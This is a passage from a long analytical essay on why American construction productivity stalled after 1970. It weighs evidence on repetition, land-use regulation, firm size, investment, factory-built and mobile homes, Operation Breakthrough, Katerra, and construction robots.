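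But a builder didn't need to be as big as Levitt to benefit. *Where Are the Economies of Scale in Homebuilding?* (Potter, 2026) draws on a history of the industry by the homebuilder Ned Eichler. Eichler wrote that firms building at least 100 houses a year became the main suppliers of American homes in the late 1940s and 1950s, and that most of the postwar improvements in production date from those years. A firm building several hundred houses a year had a substantial cost advantage over a much smaller one, but growing beyond that added little. So most of the benefit of repetition came at a scale that was fairly common, unlike Levittown's.

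Repetition was probably not the only cause of the boom. Drywall, plywood and power tools spread in the same decades, and builders were recovering from a depression that had left them with little to build. Small houses also raised the number of homes built per worker. The first Levittown model had 750 square feet and an unfinished attic, less than half the floor area of the average new single-family house in 1973. But Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction's value added per worker was also rising at the time, so small houses can't account for the whole improvement.

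### How much does repetition save?

Potter doubts that mass production on site saved much money. He finds that Levittown houses cost about as much as those of much smaller builders at the time. Older editions of the *National Construction Estimator*, a pricing guide for contractors, list lower costs for a handful of tasks when a builder put up a whole tract, but the reductions were usually only 10 to 20 per cent. Carpentry was an exception, with large labour savings in some editions.

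Hofstra University's account is more flattering, and describes the houses as the most competitively priced in any state. Their low price is weak evidence of efficient building, because the houses were very small. Buyers paid $7,500 for 750 square feet, or $10 a square foot, including the land and about $1,000 of profit. Rybczynski offers a more useful comparison, putting inflation-adjusted construction costs at about $40 a square foot for Levittown houses and $40 to $50 for modern houses by large national builders. The modern houses are also better insulated and air-conditioned. Later builders therefore came close to Levitt's costs with less standardisation, although their tools had improved over half a century.

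Potter's explanation is that builders have little cost to remove. Physically constructing a house costs about twice as much as the materials alone. When one consultancy took apart an electric BMW, it found that the parts cost on average 1.8 times as much as their materials. BMW needs an expensive factory and high volume to get the ratio that low, while builders get close to it with hand tools because turning lumber and drywall into a house takes fairly little work.

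This is a good reason to expect modest savings in cost, but it doesn't limit labour productivity in the same way. Suppose a house costs $100,000 in materials and $100,000 in labour, and crews learn to build it in half the time at the same hourly wage. The cost falls by only a quarter, to $150,000, while output per hour doubles. Potter's ratio therefore helps explain why builders buy so few machines, since a machine has to cost less than the labour it saves, but it can't show that crews are unable to work faster. If even the modest tract discounts applied to all the labour on a house, they would matter for productivity, because a 20 per cent saving in hours raises output per hour by 25 per cent.

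### The fall after 1970

Construction sites were just as irregular in 1955, when productivity was rising, as in 1975, when it was falling. Constant irregularity could explain slow growth over a long period, but not the change from growth to decline.

Builders' work may have become less repetitive. Drawing on research by D'Amico and colleagues, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the share of American housing in large projects has fallen by more than a third since the postwar years, and that developments of more than 500 acres have all but disappeared. Renovation, where hardly any two jobs are alike, grew from 25 per cent of residential construction spending in 1970 to 37 per cent in 2024. Geography caused neither change, but land-use regulation is one possible reason for the smaller projects.

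Repetition would also have to raise productivity a great deal for its loss to explain much of the decline. If crews on large projects produce 25 per cent more per hour than other crews, in line with the more generous tract discounts, and their share of working hours falls from 60 to 40 per cent, average productivity falls by about 4 per cent. Estimates of the fall since 1970 range from 30 to 40 per cent. Measurement error may account for most of that, but productivity would still have barely grown for half a century after a long period of growth. A shift to smaller projects could have caused that change only if large builders had a much bigger productivity advantage than the tract discounts suggest.

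## Did regulation, small firms or low investment hold construction back?

Land-use regulation probably deepened the decline in American construction productivity by keeping projects and firms small, but nearly all the evidence for this is correlational. Low investment explains less, because builders' capital has grown at least as fast as capital in the whole economy. Even a fairly large estimate of regulation's effect implies that, without tighter rules, construction productivity would have stayed roughly flat since 1965 while productivity in other industries grew.

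### How planning rules could shrink firms

American developers usually need local approval before they can build, and neighbours are more likely to fight a plan for 100 homes than a plan for four. D’Amico and colleagues built a model on this observation. They assume that the probability of approval falls with the size of the project:

*a(b) = min{(b₀ ÷ b)^r, 1}*

Here *b* is the number of homes in the project, *b₀* is the largest number that is sure of approval, and *r* is the strictness of the rules, between 0 and 1. At *r* = 0, officials approve everything. Suppose that *b₀* is 1 and *r* is 0.5:

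| Homes proposed | Chance of approval | Average homes approved per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 25 | 20% | 5 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 |

A developer who proposed 100 homes as one project would build 10 of them on average. Proposing them as 25 separate projects of four would raise the average to 50. Strict rules therefore push developers towards small projects.

But a manager who has to travel between all those sites can't watch costs closely on any of them. In the model, building the same homes on a developer's *s*th site costs *s*^(1/*w*) times as much as on the first, where *w* is higher if managers can supervise more sites effectively. If *w* is 5, the 32nd site costs twice as much as the first. Developers therefore stop adding sites before the extra ones make up for the smaller projects, so their firms shrink.

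Small firms have less reason to invest in technology because they build fewer homes over which to spread its cost, just as a small carmaker had less reason than Ford to buy an expensive press. They go without the technology, which lowers the whole industry's productivity.

D'Amico and colleagues' model leaves out any gain from building the same house repeatedly. It assumes that the cost per home rises with project size, so large projects help only by reducing the supervision needed and by supporting firms big enough to invest. If crews also get faster with repetition, small projects hold construction back more than the model implies.

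Some regulation can make firms larger. A fixed cost of entering an industry, such as a licence, tends to drive out some firms and leave more work for the rest, which can then spread the cost of technology over more output. D'Amico and colleagues suggest that this is one reason regulation hurt manufacturers less than construction firms. Federal agencies typically enforce factory rules after production has started, and large companies often find it easier to comply.

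### Have projects and builders become smaller?

D'Amico and colleagues track regulation over time using the number of land-use court cases per person, which rose after 1973. That is slightly late for the theory that regulation held construction back, since the industry's value added per worker was already falling by 1970. Court cases may lag behind the rules that lead to them, so the timing is weak evidence at best.

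Nobody keeps a long record of project sizes, so the researchers reconstructed one from property records in 167 counties with about half the country's population. Starting from a random house, their program looked up to 100 yards in each direction for others built in the same two-year period, then searched around each of those until it found no more. Each group of houses counted as one project. The share of new single-family homes built in the largest 1 per cent of projects fell from 37 per cent in 1950–51 to 24 per cent in 2018–19. The median project was a single house throughout, so regulation can't have shrunk the typical project.

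Data on land purchases count against a simpler explanation, offered in Conversable Economist's *Why Is Productivity Falling in the US Construction Sector* (2025), that many urban areas ran out of nearly empty land for large developments. D'Amico and colleagues examined land that developers bought for single-family homes between 2013 and 2018. The median parcel was about seven acres, and only 1 per cent were larger than 314 acres. The pattern was much the same in Atlanta, even though it still has plenty of open land. These data don't establish that regulation was the cause.

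Buyers do not seem to have turned against standardised houses either. Homes in large projects sold at a discount of less than 2 per cent to other homes, after the researchers adjusted for age, size and neighbourhood.

Homebuilding firms are small. In 2012, two fifths of the people employed in building new single-family houses worked in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 per cent in manufacturing. Among general building contractors, the share of employees in workplaces with more than 20 people rose until 1972 and then declined, reaching 53 per cent in 2016. In manufacturing, the share stayed at around 91 per cent.

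Civil engineering doesn't fit well with the theory that small firms held construction back. After the 1990s, larger workplaces regained much of the share of construction employment they had lost, mostly because heavy and civil engineering firms grew. Highway builders belong to that group, yet their productivity was flat or falling between 2002 and 2016.

### Are large builders more productive?

Larger firms build more homes per employee. Compared with firms that have fewer than 20 employees, those with 20 to 99 build 45 per cent more homes per employee, those with 100 to 499 build nearly twice as many, and those with 500 or more build about four times as many.

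These figures leave out subcontractors' labour. D'Amico and colleagues could correct for this only when they measured output in dollars. Across all kinds of construction, a firm with 10 per cent more employees had about 1.1 per cent more revenue per employee, or 1.0 per cent after they subtracted payments to subcontractors. The correction therefore makes little difference, but large firms have a much smaller advantage when output is measured in dollars than when it is measured in homes. At the corrected rate, a firm with 500 employees would have only about 60 per cent more revenue per employee than a firm with five. The advantage may be smaller in dollars because large housebuilders put up cheaper homes, or because subcontracting affects the number of homes more than it affects revenue.

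A productive firm also tends to win more work and grow, so size may be a result of productivity as well as a cause. D'Amico and colleagues had no experiment that could separate the two. Instead they calculated what would happen if construction workers were spread across large and small firms as manufacturing workers are, under different assumptions about how much of the productivity difference size itself causes:

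| Share of the difference caused by size | Gain in homes per employee | Gain in revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| All | 119% | 90% |
| Half | 59.5% | 45% |
| One tenth | 11.9% | 9% |

The often-quoted estimate that housebuilders could be 60 per cent more productive comes from the middle row. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* repeats it without mentioning that "half" is an assumption.

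Even with lenient rules, builders might never grow as large as manufacturers, because a factory can serve the whole country from one place. D'Amico and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the firm sizes of industries such as shops and restaurants, which also have to be near their customers. The gain in homes per employee fell only slightly, to 53.5 per cent. Even a 60 per cent gain would happen only once, and on a logarithmic scale it would close about a fifth of the tenfold gap that has opened since 1939 between factory output per worker and homes built per worker.

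### Strict and lenient places

If regulation keeps builders small, they should be smallest where the rules are strictest. D'Amico and colleagues tested this with a 2006 Wharton School survey of about 2,600 communities. One standard deviation on the survey's index of regulation is roughly the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco, where the rules are stricter.

| Outcome | Difference where rules are one standard deviation stricter |
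|---|---|
| Revenue per construction workplace | –10.8% |
| Share of building-construction employees in firms of more than 100 | –4.3 percentage points |
| Revenue per employee | –5.4% |
| Capital per employee | –5% |
| Homes built per resident | –20.2% |

All of these are correlations. The researchers adjusted for population, density and house prices, but cities with strict regulation could differ in other ways that keep builders small, such as steeper land or older neighbourhoods. The last three rows need extra caution because the survey missed many places, so those estimates use an index predicted from population, density, schooling and region. Some of the apparent effect of regulation could therefore be an effect of region or schooling, although D'Amico and colleagues report similar results with the survey's original scores.

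The difference in revenue per employee is also small compared with a national decline of 30 to 40 per cent. But a comparison between cities could understate the damage. If small firms in California and Massachusetts fail to develop better methods, builders in Texas can't adopt those methods either, and the loss won't appear as a difference between the states.

Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, also found that regulation reduces productivity growth. In Peng's comparison of American states, which Lesprom summarises, approval delays did the most harm. Limits on building size and height, local approval requirements and fees on new development contributed too. Peng attributes the harm partly to fees and approvals keeping new developers out and weakening competition. D'Amico and colleagues agree that regulation does harm, but under their model barriers of that kind should usually leave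 fewer and larger firms, which is hard to reconcile with an industry full of tiny ones.

In a healthy market, productive firms expand at the expense of unproductive ones, so average productivity rises even if no individual firm becomes more productive. Goolsbee and Syverson tested whether states with more productive builders gained a larger share of national construction between 1972 and 2017. Those states did not gain share, and over five-year periods they tended to lose it.

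Restrictive planning could cause this by stopping builders from expanding where they are most productive. But the test measures productivity in dollars per worker, so builders in high-price states may look more efficient than they are. A temporary boom could also produce the five-year result, because it raises both output per worker and a state's share of construction, and both fall when it ends.

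### Patents, research and new machines

Even if homes in the largest projects took a quarter as much labour as other homes, the fall in those projects' share would have reduced homes per worker by only about 12 per cent. D'Amico and colleagues' theory therefore depends heavily on its last step, in which small firms stop improving their methods.

They use patents to test this step. Patents for construction, manufacturing and other industries rose and fell together until the 1950s. By 1967, construction patents had nearly returned to their 1930 level, while the other two groups were about 50 per cent above theirs. The gap widened afterwards, especially from 1990. Construction's share of all American patents fell from a peak of 8.5 per cent in 1909 to 2.5 per cent in 2020. Some of that decline came long before modern land-use regulation, so regulation can't be the whole cause.

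The gap in research spending is even wider. Over the past fifty years, listed construction companies spent about $4 of every $10,000 of revenue on research and development, while listed manufacturers spent $358. Listed companies are a poor sample of an industry made up mostly of tiny firms, but a broader survey also found less innovation in construction. In that survey, 15.4 per cent of construction firms said they had introduced a new business process between 2017 and 2019, compared with 22.6 per cent of other firms.

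Builders don't need to invent their own equipment, because suppliers can do it for them. But D'Amico and colleagues found that the manufacturers who supply construction also fell behind the rest of manufacturing in patents after 1980. American zoning doesn't limit the size of a company that makes excavators or windows. It could still discourage such a company from inventing if thousands of small builders are a poor market for expensive new machines, but that link is less direct than the one in the model.

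Peng puts more weight on machines. Builders already had bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes in the 1950s, and later changes were mostly incremental. Industrial machines rose from 4 per cent of construction costs in 1948 to 12 per cent in 1968, then slipped to 10 per cent in the 1970s and stayed there. The timing of that turn fits the productivity record better than the rise in land-use court cases does. However, cost shares are an imperfect guide to machine use, because a machine that gets cheaper can take a smaller share of costs even if builders use it more.

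Peng estimates that new technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to construction productivity growth since 1965, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries. Construction gained little from advances elsewhere because the biggest ones came in fields such as computing and chemicals, which are far from its supply chain. Construction productivity fell by 0.6 per cent a year over the period, while productivity in the whole economy grew by 1.6 per cent. Slower innovation, a shortfall of 0.2 to 0.5 points a year, would explain between a tenth and a quarter of that difference.

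### Did builders invest too little?

Goolsbee and Syverson found little evidence that a shortage of equipment held construction back. Between 1950 and 2020, the value of construction's capital rose 7.8-fold, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy. That growth didn't slow noticeably after 1970, and capital per worker also rose slightly faster in construction than elsewhere.

These figures compare growth rather than levels, so builders may still own far less equipment per worker than manufacturers do. But builders also had little equipment in the 1950s, when their productivity was rising. The capital data and Peng's findings together suggest that builders kept buying machines, but that the newer machines did much the same jobs as the old ones.

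Investment in software and research doesn't match the timing of construction's decline either. Software and research made up 4.0 per cent of construction's capital in 2020, compared with 7.4 per cent across the economy, and the national accounts record none for construction before 1970. Builders' productivity therefore rose quickly when no such investment was recorded and fell after it began to appear in the accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that falling investment in technology caused the decline. D'Amico and colleagues could answer that the most valuable postwar innovations, such as Levitt's sequence of specialised crews, would not have been counted as research.

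Builders also have good reason to be wary of expensive machines, because demand for buildings rises and falls sharply. *Explaining the construction industry's productivity problem*, an Economist article in On-Site Magazine, makes the general point that firms facing uncertainty prefer hiring people to buying equipment. Suppose a machine costs $50,000 a year to own and replaces workers who would earn $60,000 in a busy year. With steady work, the machine saves $10,000 a year. If there is no work one year in three, a builder who lays off the workers pays an average of $40,000 a year, while the machine still costs $50,000.

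Renting solves part of this problem, since one builder can use a machine while another has no work for it. It helps less in a national slump, when many customers return machines at once, so rental companies have to charge enough in good years to cover the bad ones.

Unstable demand probably discourages automation, but it is a poor explanation for the downturn. Housebuilding also swung widely before 1970, yet builders' capital grew quickly in those years.

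### Subcontractors, unions and lawsuits

Dividing a project among many firms weakens the incentive to improve it. Suppose a plumber could spend two extra hours routing pipes so that the electrician saves ten. A company that employed both would save eight hours, but if they work for separate firms at fixed prices, the plumber's employer loses two hours and has no reason to allow the extra work. A general contractor could renegotiate both prices, but the bargaining may cost more than the eight hours are worth on a single building.

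Oxford Economics' *The Construction Productivity Challenge in Australia* (2025) attributes the industry's slow adoption of new methods to fragmentation of this kind and to contracts that go to the lowest bidder. A contractor that has cut its price to win a job has little left to spend on a method that might pay off only on later projects.

There is no evidence that subcontracting increased at the right time to explain the American downturn. Purchases from other firms, which include subcontracted work and materials, fell as a share of construction revenue between the early 1950s and the late 2010s. Subcontracting could have risen while materials purchases fell, but the totals provide no evidence of this.

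Potter gives examples of other obstacles:

- Plumbers' unions have lobbied against plastic pipes, which are easier to install than copper.
- The union of lift installers resists prefabrication, and American rules require larger lifts than European ones do.
- In New York, strict rules on tower cranes and a law that lets injured workers sue their employers raise the cost of building.
- Many building codes specify how to build something instead of how well it must perform, so a new method may need a change in the code. Tall timber buildings took more than a decade to enter the model code that states draw on.

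These obstacles raise costs, and some block methods that would save labour, but most are too local or narrow to change a national average much. Unions are an unlikely cause of the long decline, because they represented a much larger share of construction workers in the 1950s and 1960s than they do now.

### Why did other countries slow down too?

Construction productivity has also stalled or fallen in many countries whose land-use rules differ from America's. It fell in 16 of 29 mostly rich countries between 1996 and 2019, and Kuusi, Kulvik and Junnonen report negligible growth in European construction since 2001. *Stagnant Construction Productivity Is a Worldwide Problem* reasonably argues that if productivity isn't improving elsewhere, rules peculiar to the United States aren't what is holding it back. Japan is perhaps the strongest evidence against the land-use explanation, because its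 construction productivity has been flat since the 1970s even though its national zoning system is more permissive than most American local rules.

Stricter regulation could explain both why construction productivity slowed across the major advanced economies and why the American slowdown was unusually bad. NAHB's *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026), which summarises Peng's research, reports that land-use regulation became stricter across these economies over the past 50 years, and most of all in the United States. Finlayson notes in *Goldman Sachs on Construction Productivity* that construction productivity also fell further there than in the other countries Peng studied.

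Peng estimates from the comparison between countries that tighter regulation has taken 0.7 percentage points a year off American construction productivity growth since the 1960s. By that estimate, productivity would otherwise have grown by about 0.1 per cent a year instead of falling by 0.6 per cent. The effect of regulation is about a third of the difference in productivity growth between construction and the whole economy. NAHB, the homebuilders' trade association, which campaigns for lighter regulation, reports the share as 40 per cent, with slow innovation and measurement error contributing 20 per cent each and the rest unexplained.

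The estimate is based on a few countries that differ in many ways besides their planning rules. It is more convincing as an explanation of why America lagged behind other countries than of why nearly all of them did badly.

A place that suddenly relaxes its rules offers a better test. In 2016, Auckland in New Zealand allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land. Greenaway-McGrevy (2025), in *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?*, compared the city with a weighted combination of other places and estimated that the reform roughly doubled permits for new homes per resident within five years. Matthew Maltman of the e61 Institute, an Australian think tank, studied productivity in Auckland and in Upper Hutt, near Wellington, which also relaxed its zoning. According to AAP's *NZ offers blueprint for home building productivity fix*, he found that construction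 productivity growth in both cities surged relative to the rest of the country immediately after the changes.

Construction productivity in New Zealand was already rising before the reforms. MSCNewsWire's *Productivity distribution and drivers of productivity growth in the construction industry* reports that labour productivity at the average construction firm grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 2001 and 2012, compared with 0.5 per cent across the measured economy. Maltman's comparison with the rest of the country removes any national trend, but not the effects of a local boom. Crews tend to produce more per hour when they have plenty of work. The reform also let builders replace detached houses with townhouses, which usually take fewer hours each, so the number of homes built per hour could rise without any crew working faster. Busier crews or larger projects also explain an immediate surge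 better than D'Amico and colleagues' last step does, because firms need years to grow and develop new methods.

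## What happened when buildings were made in factories?

Moving housebuilding into factories has not given it the productivity growth of other manufacturing. Between 1987 and 2016, American plants making homes and other wood products raised output per hour about as fast as builders working on site, but less than half as fast as manufacturers overall.

Prefabrication is a partial test of the idea that building sites hold construction back, because it moves the work into a structured environment while the product remains a building. If the site were the whole problem, factory-made homes should have become steadily cheaper and taken over the market. Instead, Goldman Sachs reports that prefabricated homes fell from about a third of new American homes at their peak in the 1960s to about 5 per cent now. The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reports that modular homes, a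 narrower category of homes that arrive in sections and have to meet local building codes, make up 4 per cent of new single-family homes. Most are small second dwellings on existing plots.

### Productivity in mobile-home plants

Manufactured homes, often called mobile homes, provide the clearest American evidence. Workers build them on an indoor assembly line, and trucks deliver them nearly finished. Since 1976 they have had to meet a single federal code instead of thousands of local ones. *Productivity in Manufactured Housing* (2026), an essay covering 1958 to 2018, measures output as it leaves the plant, so it excludes land, permits and installation.

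Real value added per worker in mobile-home plants rose from $22,000 in 1958 to $63,000 in the late 1990s, in 1997 dollars, or about 2.7 per cent a year. Construction's value added per worker fell for most of that time, although the two series use different price indexes. Growth in the plants then stopped, and their value added per worker was still near its peak in the late 2010s. By then, other makers of wood products, which had started at a similar level, had nearly twice as much value added per worker.

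Physical output per worker stayed above five homes a year until the mid-1990s, then fell to about 2.5 by the mid-2000s. Part of the drop reflects larger homes. Double-wides, which travel as two sections, rose from half of all units in 1996 to more than three quarters in 2003. Many plants also began making their own cabinets instead of buying them, which added workers without adding homes. But in the essay's calculations, weighting each type of home by its price made the decline only slightly smaller.

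TFP rose until 1999, then fell by more than 40 per cent by 2015, to below its 1960 level. The fall coincided with a collapse in demand. Many buyers had relied on risky loans secured on the home but not the land, and when lenders stopped making them, shipments dropped from about 375,000 a year to fewer than 80,000. A plant that loses most of its orders can lay off workers but still has its building and tooling, so output per worker can stay steady while TFP falls. The essay attributes the steady labour productivity to investment in more capital per worker, but idle equipment would produce the same figures.

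The official series for output per hour shows weaker performance in the earlier years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* groups mobile-home plants with makers of prefabricated wood buildings and miscellaneous wood goods. The table compares that group with the Bureau's index for all wood products, and with the rates for manufacturing and site-based housebuilding given earlier.

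| Industry | Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile homes, prefabricated wood buildings and miscellaneous wood goods | 1987–2016 | 1.1 |
| Single-family housebuilding on site | 1987–2016 | 1.1 |
| All wood products | 1987–2017 | 1.2 |
| All manufacturing | 1987–2016 | About 2.6 |
| Mobile homes, prefabricated wood buildings and miscellaneous wood goods | 1987–2023 | 0.3 |
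| All manufacturing | 1987–2023 | About 2.1 |

The finding that factories matched site builders overstates the factories' performance, because 2016 was their best year. By 2023 their output per hour had fallen by 18 per cent. The series is also erratic, rising by a fifth between 2019 and 2020, so small differences in these growth rates mean little. But the gap with manufacturing as a whole is too large to be explained by the choice of years.

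Some of the weakness may be measurement error, as with site-built houses. The federal code has become stricter about insulation and wind resistance, but the price index for mobile homes doesn't count these improvements as extra output. That index, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, rose about fivefold between June 1981 and December 2025, while consumer prices rose about three and a half times. Better homes could account for part of the difference, but carmakers managed to lower their real prices.

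### What a factory adds to the cost of a house

A factory saves labour on some tasks but adds others. Potter explains that the manufacturer has to divide the building into pieces small enough for a truck, strengthen them to survive the journey, and add connectors so that a crew can join them on site. A house built entirely on site needs none of this work. HUD (1972) listed the cost of moving modules among the greatest drawbacks of industrialised housing.

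Suppose a house costs $100,000 in materials and $100,000 in labour to build on site. A factory takes over $60,000 of that labour and does it in half the hours at the same wage, which saves $30,000. The house then travels 500 miles at $13.50 a mile, in line with the $13 to $14 that *Productivity in Manufactured Housing* gives for mobile homes. The plant costs $5 million a year to own and run, however many houses it makes. The remaining figures are also invented, but they show how the saving can disappear:

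| Per house | Plant makes 500 a year | Plant makes 250 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved in the factory | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Transport | –$6,750 | –$6,750 |
| Extra timber and connectors | –$4,000 | –$4,000 |
| Labour to join the sections on site | –$6,000 | –$6,000 |
| Share of plant costs | –$10,000 | –$20,000 |
| Net saving | $3,250 | –$6,750 |

Whether the plant is busy or half-empty, the building work takes 24 per cent less labour, so output per hour rises by nearly a third. But the busy plant cuts the cost of the house by less than 2 per cent, and the half-empty plant raises it. A site builder who loses half their orders in a slump loses much less money than a factory would, because they can send subcontractors home and return rented equipment.

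Transport also stops manufacturers from consolidating production when demand falls. A carmaker can close one plant and supply the whole country from another, but the limit of about a day's drive means that a mobile-home plant in Alabama can't take over the customers of one that closes in Oregon. A national market of 100,000 homes a year is therefore a collection of regional markets, some too small to keep any plant busy.

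Individual projects can do much better than this example. *Potential Pathways to Scale Innovative Construction Methods in California* (Hawke, Aguilar and Pullen, 2026) reports documented savings of up to 20 per cent on timber apartment buildings of three or four storeys. Projects that rely heavily on factory work can also finish 40 to 50 per cent sooner. But a shorter schedule doesn't mean less labour. If the foundations and the modules each take four months, doing both at once shortens the schedule by four months but takes the same number of hours of work.

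Despite these results, factory-built housing makes up less than 5 per cent of new homes in California by some estimates. Hawke and colleagues interviewed more than 65 people in and around the industry, who complained that 540 local jurisdictions enforce building codes differently and sometimes reinspect work that state inspectors passed in the factory. They wanted steadier orders and more consistent rules before the state put any money into new plants. Inconsistent local codes do hinder modular builders, but they can't explain why productivity also stalled in mobile-home plants, which have had a single code since 1976.

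### Operation Breakthrough

In May 1969 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) launched Operation Breakthrough to try to create a market large enough for factories to produce homes in volume. According to HUD's *Operation Breakthrough*, HUD chose 22 producers from more than 200 applicants, including General Electric, the aluminium company Alcoa and a firm carrying the Levitt name. They built more than 2,900 prototype homes on nine sites, an average of about 130 per producer, before moving to volume production.

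Finding enough customers for any one design was a harder problem than developing new technology. About two thirds of the technologies that HUD evaluated were essentially off the shelf, according to *Inside the Space-Age Bid To Build Millions of Homes in Factories* (2026). HUD's *Operation Breakthrough Phase I DDHS* named the fragmented market as perhaps the most important constraint, since even the largest builder supplied no more than 1 or 2 per cent of the country's homes.

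By March 1976 the producers had completed 18,000 of the planned 25,000 subsidised homes. Congress had set a target of 26 million new homes in ten years, so the programme's whole output was less than 1 per cent of the average annual target.

GAO's *Operation Breakthrough* (1976), a report by Congress's auditors, concluded that the programme had not proved most of its building methods marketable. It gave three reasons: the housing market fell unexpectedly, HUD suspended the mortgage subsidies that were supposed to bring in buyers, and some of the systems had little potential to save money. Weak demand therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure.

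Watkins, in *HUD and PD&R's Early Contributions to Innovation in Building Technologies*, adds political causes, including limited funding and resistance from craft unions, homebuilders and zoning boards. Watkins, who took part in the programme, doesn't consider it a failure, because its lessons are still useful to people trying to build more affordable housing. Even the auditors credited it with supporting statewide building codes and exploring new ways of evaluating houses. It is unclear how much labour or money the factories saved, and the auditors criticised HUD for failing to answer Congress's questions about the cost savings.

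### Katerra

Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015, tried to produce buildings at factory scale with private money. It raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and planned to design buildings, make their parts and assemble them on site. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

Former insiders and competitors disagree about the lesson of Katerra's failure. Sacra's *Master One Housing Product First* draws on an interview with Alexis Rivas, who runs Cover, a company that makes homes from factory-built panels. On this account, Katerra expanded into too many building types, regions and factories before it had a good product, and it failed to deliver on cost, speed or profit. Cover instead makes one kind of building in one region and refines it with each installation.

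Potter, who worked at Katerra, blames its failure more on the industry than on the company. In TBPN Digest's *Why construction productivity keeps falling* (2025), he argues that one-off projects on different sites never gave Katerra the repetition that factory methods need. Rivas has a commercial interest in the view that a more focused company can succeed, but Katerra's collapse is consistent with both explanations. A focused company like Cover is a better test of Potter's view, especially once it tries to sell outside its home region.

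### Sweden and Japan

Building homes in factories has lasted longer in Sweden and Japan. Swedish factories make the timber walls of most new detached houses. In Japan, roughly one new home in eight is prefabricated, and several large companies have sold such homes for decades.

*HUD's Past, Present, and Future Role in Accelerating U.S. Offsite Construction*, by Rupnik, Smith and Schmetterer, compares government policy in these countries with policy in the United States and Britain. Japan has certified whole housing systems since 1962, so a manufacturer can seek approval for a method of building rather than for each house separately. Sweden guaranteed volume through its Million Homes Programme of 1965 to 1974, which produced about a million homes for a population of around eight million. It later rewrote its building code to specify how a building must perform, leaving the choice of materials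 and methods to the builder.

Rupnik and colleagues conclude that building in factories needs both regulatory reform and pooled demand before it can grow. They found that policies HUD had supported in the 1960s, but never fully developed, influenced the Japanese and Swedish industries. The comparison is good evidence that governments can keep factories in business, but weaker evidence of higher productivity, because the researchers, who run a consultancy on offsite construction, chose countries where the industry had matured. An older HUD report was less favorable, finding only scattered successes abroad and slow adoption by homebuilders.

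Japan also shows that a long-lived prefabrication industry doesn't necessarily make houses cheap. Its largest prefab manufacturers compete on quality, earthquake resistance and service, and their homes often cost more than site-built ones. Prefabrication on this scale also hasn't been enough to lift Japan's flat construction productivity. The factories could have raised productivity without lifting the construction figures much, because builders still put up most Japanese homes mainly on site and part of any factory gain would be counted under manufacturing.

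### Automated housing factories

Several companies are now adding robots to their factories, and the largest claims come from China. Xinhua's *Shenzhen smart factory produces modular building units every 20 minutes* (2026) describes a plant with more than 80 robots and other smart machines that completes over 70 per cent of a building indoors and cuts construction time by more than 60 per cent. Xinhua is a state news agency, and its figures measure speed rather than labour productivity. At one module every 20 minutes, the plant would make 24 in an eight-hour shift. Each module would take 80 hours of labour if the shift had 240 workers, and 333 hours if it had 1,000.

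American automated plants are much smaller. Reframe Systems, founded by former Amazon Robotics executives, has a "micro-factory" in Andover, Massachusetts, where robots scan codes on building materials to determine how the parts fit together. People still do much of the finishing, including drywall and plumbing, according to *Robotic Housing Manufacturer Chooses Mass. for Growth* (Adams, 2026). The company has raised another $40 million and leased space for a plant that could make up to 500 apartments a year, about ten times its current capacity.

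Promise Robotics, a Canadian company, is trying to reduce the risk of owning a plant by selling production to builders as a service. Evertiq's *Promise signs deal with D.R. Horton to expand Physical AI production* (2026) reports an agreement covering at least 1,250 homes over several years. The deal is a trial for D.R. Horton, which sells more than 80,000 homes a year, but it could give Promise the steady orders that earlier factories lacked, at least while the contract lasts.

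There are still no independent figures for labour hours per home in these plants. GAO's *Housing Construction Innovations*, published in November 2026, concludes that offsite building can shorten projects and that automated cutting can reduce waste, but it also identifies high up-front costs. A Clemson University project that HUD has funded since February 2025 includes building homes in Texas from prefabricated timber parts to demonstrate the savings in cost and time. The project should provide better evidence about prefabricated parts, but not about robots.

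### Hand tools under a roof

Mobile-home plants are an imperfect test of factory production because they use few of its methods. *Productivity in Manufactured Housing* reports that most still rely on hand tools and manual assembly, and many use paper records to track homes along the line. A plant usually has a single line, so one slow station delays everyone. On a double-wide, the half with the plumbing takes much more labour than the other, but the two move forward together, so some workers have to wait. Ford's engineers spent months removing such imbalances.

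Low volume discourages plants from buying expensive machines, but it can't be the only reason for their slow progress. Shipments of mobile homes roughly doubled between 1991 and 1998, while the official measure of output per hour rose by only about 2 per cent. The essay also attributes the slow progress to isolated rural plants, long-serving managers and little recruitment from other industries. If that is right, restoring demand would fill empty factories but might not modernise them.

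American experience therefore can't show what a modern, automated plant with large and steady orders would achieve. Mobile-home makers had volume for a while but little automation, Breakthrough's producers lost their market, and Katerra had money but no settled product. Their experience does show that a controlled workplace isn't enough by itself.

Prefabrication has worked for parts such as roof trusses, windows and drywall, which builders routinely buy from factories because they are standardised and much easier to ship than a finished room. Potter notes that the spread of these parts didn't stop construction costs from rising, though costs might have risen faster without them. Factories already make many of the parts that are easiest to produce in bulk, and much of the labour left on site goes into fitting them to a particular building.

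## How much labour have single-task construction robots saved?

Single-task robots have often halved the labour needed for their task, and sometimes cut it by far more, but they have barely changed the labour needed for a whole building. Bloomberg's *The Final Robotics Frontier* (2018) reported that the Japanese contractor Shimizu expected its newest robots to save about 1 per cent of the labour on a typical high-rise, and thought even 10 per cent would be difficult.

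A large saving on a task can disappear in the total because each task is a small part of the work:

*share of project labour saved = task's share of project labour × share of the task's labour saved*

If ceiling panels take 2 per cent of the hours on a building, a robot that removes three quarters of that work saves 1.5 per cent of the total. Shimizu's robots, which installed panels, welded columns and carried materials, were similarly limited. Claims Journal (2018) reports that they cut the number of workers on a task to a third or a quarter, but could do only about 1 per cent of construction work. A 30-storey office tower takes roughly half a million days of labour, so a 1 per cent saving is about 5,000 days.

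### A robot that sprayed fireproofing

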